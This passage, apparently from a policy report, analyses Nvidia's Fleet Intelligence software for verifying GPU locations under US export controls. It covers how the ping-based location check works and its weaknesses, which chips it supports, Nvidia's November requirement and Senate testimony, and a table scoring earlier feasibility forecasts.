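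A pass shows that a genuine GPU with approved firmware produced the measurements, but it doesn't show where the GPU is. An Nvidia official told Reuters in December 2025 that the software would use the time delay in communicating with Nvidia-run servers to determine location. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) gives a similar description of the tool that neoclouds must now use.

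IAPS tried this method on real signal times to a landmark server in Osaka. The time from Tokyo gave a radius of 933 km, which made a location in China implausible, but the time from Shanghai gave 4,848 km, which left both Japan and China possible. Fleet Intelligence can clear an honest owner this way only if Nvidia has a server close enough to the chip.

Neither Nvidia's user guide nor its technical post lists landmark servers or describes a location check. The guide describes "compute zones", which are groups of machines in the same data centre, state or country. A new machine starts without a zone, and the operator assigns one. Since version 1.3.0 of the agent, operators can also set the zone on the machine itself. Because the operator chooses the zone, a smuggler could label a server in Shenzhen as being in Malaysia.

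Nvidia may be timing the signals inside its cloud service, in which case reading the agent's code would not show how the calculation works. An outside expert would also want to know which part of the server answers the timed message. If the main processor answers, a smuggler could use an ordinary server in Malaysia to reply quickly and forward the attestation requests to GPUs in China. This would fail if the GPU itself had to sign a fresh challenge as part of the timed reply, because the signal would then have to travel to China and back.

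Signing also makes the location estimate less accurate, because each millisecond the GPU takes to reply adds 100 km to the radius in which it could be. If signing took 10 milliseconds and Nvidia did not correct for it, a chip next to the landmark could appear to be up to 1,000 km away.

### Supported chips and claimed accuracy

Fleet Intelligence monitors the Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations but supports attestation only on Blackwell and Rubin. Version 1.3.0 of the agent added the older Ampere and Ada Lovelace chips, presumably for monitoring alone, since Hopper was the first generation with confidential computing. In December 2025 Nvidia was looking at ways to extend the location feature to Hopper and Ampere. At the general release five months later, the tool still did not support attestation on Hopper.

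This is a serious gap for export enforcement because the H100, H200 and H20 are all Hopper chips. A foreign neocloud with H200s could install the agent and show BIS a list of them, but the tool would not provide signed proof that they were the chips Nvidia had sold. Inspectors would have to get that proof separately, through the attestation Hopper chips already offer for confidential computing.

The Nvidia official said the location estimate would be about as good as those from other internet-based services. That standard is vague, but it fits what outside experts expected. Tim Fist, who directs emerging technology policy at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters in May 2025 that such tracking would give a country-level location. IAPS had put the precision of delay-based methods at roughly 10 to 1,000 km. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds;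 Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a CSET figure of about 20 miles at best.

To confine a chip to a 20-mile (about 32 km) radius by timing alone, the landmark would need a reply within about a third of a millisecond, so it would have to be in or near the same city as the chip. Even then, the result might not show which country the chip is in, because central Singapore and Johor Bahru in Malaysia are less than 20 miles apart. Telling Malaysia from China is much easier and usually matters more for US export controls.

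Nvidia's public descriptions of the tool include no test results. The most useful results would be the share of chips it places in the wrong country and the share of chips with honest operators that it cannot locate at all.

### What the November announcement left open

Nvidia described Fleet Intelligence as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. Customers would therefore hold the evidence and show it to BIS. Nvidia did not say whether it would itself alert BIS if a chip failed the check or stopped reporting.

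The announcement also gave no start date, as Voltgrid News pointed out, and did not specify which chip models the requirement covers or whether it applies to chips that neoclouds already own. It is also unclear whether "non-US" refers to the company or the site. Martin mentions International Computer Concepts, an Illinois-based Nvidia partner with a hub in Malaysia. The announcement does not establish whether such a firm would have to comply if it rented out chips there.

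Nvidia also did not explain what would happen to a neocloud that refused to use the software. Nvidia could withhold partner status, as it reportedly did in Southeast Asia, or stop selling the company new chips. It has little power over chips it has already delivered. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*, Nvidia could not switch off GPUs that the data showed had reached China, although it might be able to work out how they got there.

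Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. In late 2023, the company sold about that many H100s every three weeks, or 422,000 a quarter. Nvidia did not say how many of the covered GPUs are outside the United States or support attestation. Most of their owners presumably chose to install the software, and smugglers would have been least likely to install it.

Three days after the announcement, Jensen Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In his written testimony, he said that Nvidia had "developed and deployed" Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling, but that no company could stop smuggling alone (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

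In his written testimony, Huang gives no further detail on when the requirement will start or how Nvidia will enforce it, and he cites no case in which the software found a diverted chip. He referred to media reports about possible diversion by Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer, and said that Nvidia was still investigating. His testimony is therefore evidence that the software is in use, but not that it can detect diverted chips.

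The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, was also concerned about Chinese developers using advanced chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand over the internet, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. A location check can't detect this remote use because the chips are where they should be. Nvidia is dealing with remote access separately by applying the Commerce Department's new rules, and it will continue to check customers' sites after delivery.

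### The forecasts scored

IAPS claimed that software location checks were feasible, so one working product is enough to confirm the claim. CNAS estimated how long tamper protection would take once a leading firm started work on it. If no firm has started, the lack of a product is not evidence against the estimate. In the table, "borne out" means the prediction came true. "Not yet tested" means nobody has met the forecast's conditions or nobody has published the evidence needed to judge it.

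| Claim | Conditions | What shipped | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software location checks are feasible in the near future (IAPS, 2024) | Secure keys on the chip, a program to send replies, landmark servers | Optional software, disclosed after 19 months and released after 24 | Borne out |
| They would cost under $1 million for several years (IAPS, 2024) | A few dozen landmark servers at most | A free tool on Nvidia's own servers, with no published cost | Not yet tested |
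| The technology to locate chips already exists (bill's sponsors, 2025) | None stated | Software that uses security functions already in Blackwell | Borne out for a rough location |
| Tracking would give a country-level location (Fist, 2025) | The chip communicates with a secure server | Software for which Nvidia claims similar accuracy | Plausible, but not yet tested in public |
| Mandatory on-chip mechanisms are "potentially infeasible" (Semiconductor Industry Association, 2026) | A mandate covering the whole industry | Software from one maker | Doubtful for basic checks, not yet tested for stronger ones |
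| Adequate tamper protection takes 18 months to 4 years (CNAS, 2024) | A leading firm makes a serious effort | No tamper-evident accelerator | Not yet tested |
| Firmware licences could arrive within 12 months at best (Petrie, 2024) | A chip maker starts almost at once | No licensing firmware | Not yet tested |
| A flexHEG retrofit takes 2 to 4 years (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) | A major project and easy integration | Early prototypes only | Not yet tested |

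IAPS was right about feasibility, but "in the near future" is so vague that the forecast was easy to meet. A forecast of one year would have been wrong. The paper was more specific about the system's design. It described a system in which owners could make verifiable claims about their chips' locations without giving outsiders a way to monitor them at will, and Nvidia's design is similar.

IAPS also suggested starting with chips at high risk of diversion and combining the checks with a central register. Nvidia instead started with customers who volunteered, and its tool's inventory lists only the machines that customers enrol, so it cannot serve as a central register.

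The cost forecast is hard to assess even in principle, because IAPS mainly estimated the cost of landmark servers, while Nvidia's location check shares its servers and staff with a much larger monitoring service. The forecast that development could take as little as six months cannot be assessed without knowing when Nvidia started. Nvidia had working software within seven months if it began when the bill appeared in May 2025, but it may have needed more than a year if it began when IAPS published its paper.

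The bill's sponsors made a stronger claim than IAPS, saying the technology already existed. Foster told Reuters that much of it was built into Nvidia's chips, and independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed with him. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, also said the technology existed. Nvidia's software supports their claim because it needed no new silicon. Nvidia's statement that it could not track its chips could still have been true if the parts existed but nobody had yet combined them into a working system.

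The sponsors' timetable may still have been unrealistic. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported that they introduced the House bill on 15 May 2025. If it had become law that day, its 180-day deadline would have fallen on 11 November, about a month before Nvidia disclosed the software and six months before the general release. Nvidia might have moved faster under a legal deadline, so its voluntary schedule doesn't show that the deadline was impossible.

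Foster also wanted chips that would not start without a valid export licence. Reuters described this as technically more complex than tracking, and nothing like it has shipped.

Nvidia's release also weakens some of the sceptics' forecasts. Transformer reported that in July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and other trade groups asked Congress for a "comprehensive technical feasibility and standardization review" before it legislated. Nvidia had working software five months later. Other chip makers may not be able to do the same, and the result may not satisfy a regulator, so a review could still help set common standards.

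Semiconductor Engineering quoted a warning that location tracking would bring "huge costs", drain batteries and be easy to defeat. The warning was about devices that find their position from nearby Wi-Fi hotspots and stop working outside an approved area. A GPU in a data centre has no battery, and a ping-based check needs no map of hotspots. The security concern still applies, and only an independent attack test could show how hard Nvidia's check is to fool.

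Nvidia's software relies on keys that Nvidia had already put in its chips and adds no shield, seal or tamper sensor, so it is not evidence for or against the CNAS range. CNAS had urged leading firms to "move early to build and harden" the extra security features, but no firm has announced a tamper-evident accelerator. The work whose duration CNAS estimated may never have started, though a chip maker could be doing it in secret.

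Even if work had begun when CNAS published its report, the range would not end until January 2028. If a leading firm began in December 2026, it would finish between June 2028 and December 2030, based on the same range.

### Politics, engineering and customer demand

Engineering alone does not explain why the software took until December 2025 to appear. Hopper's confidential computing became generally available for single GPUs in April 2024, shortly before IAPS published its paper, so Nvidia already had keys on its chips and a way to check their signatures. Fleet Intelligence also reuses existing tools for managing GPUs.

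Engineering may still explain when the feature arrived on Blackwell, the first generation to get it. Nvidia listed Blackwell's single-GPU confidential computing as generally available in August 2025, and it demonstrated the location software in the months before December. If Nvidia had decided to rely on Blackwell's stronger attestation, it could not easily have offered a finished product much earlier.

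Customer demand explains most of the tool's other features. Nvidia drew on its experience running hundreds of thousands of GPUs in its own cloud, where overheating and faulty parts are expensive. Lambda's chief scientific officer praised the software for catching failures and early warning signs. On its GPU Health page, Nvidia advertised better power management, cooling, performance and reliability, but not location checks.

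Demand for monitoring explains the location check itself less well, because an owner normally knows which country its data centre is in. The check is useful mainly for finding stolen chips or for proving the chips' location to somebody else, such as an export-control agency.

Political pressure explains that part better. By December 2025 the White House and members of both parties had called for measures against smuggling, and prosecutors had brought cases involving more than $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. The timing suggests that this pressure was the cause but does not prove it, since Nvidia may have begun work before the bill appeared. China's complaints about backdoors also gave the company a reason to keep the feature optional and to describe it as fleet management.

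Nvidia published its blog post the day after Reuters revealed the software, and might otherwise have waited until the product was ready. The 19 months between the IAPS paper and the disclosure therefore partly reflect how long the project stayed private.

The evidence that political pressure influenced Nvidia is strongest for the November 2026 requirement. Nvidia announced it on a Monday. House lawmakers questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours the next day, and the Senate hearing followed on Thursday. Dille (2026), in *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, both reported the announcement in connection with Huang's appearance before Congress.

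Nvidia announced the requirement along with several other compliance measures, including a new chief compliance officer. Its board had recently set up a committee to oversee export controls. The software had been generally available for six months by then, and Nvidia did not mention any new technical feature that had made the requirement possible. Customers had no obvious reason to ask for a requirement, since those who wanted the software could already install it for free.

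Nvidia's internal records could show more precisely why it built the location check. Scott said at the hearing that he would demand that the company preserve all its documents on the matters under investigation. If the committee obtained the planning records for Fleet Intelligence, those records could show who asked for the location check and when engineers began work on it. That start date is needed to compare Nvidia's development time with IAPS's six-month estimate.
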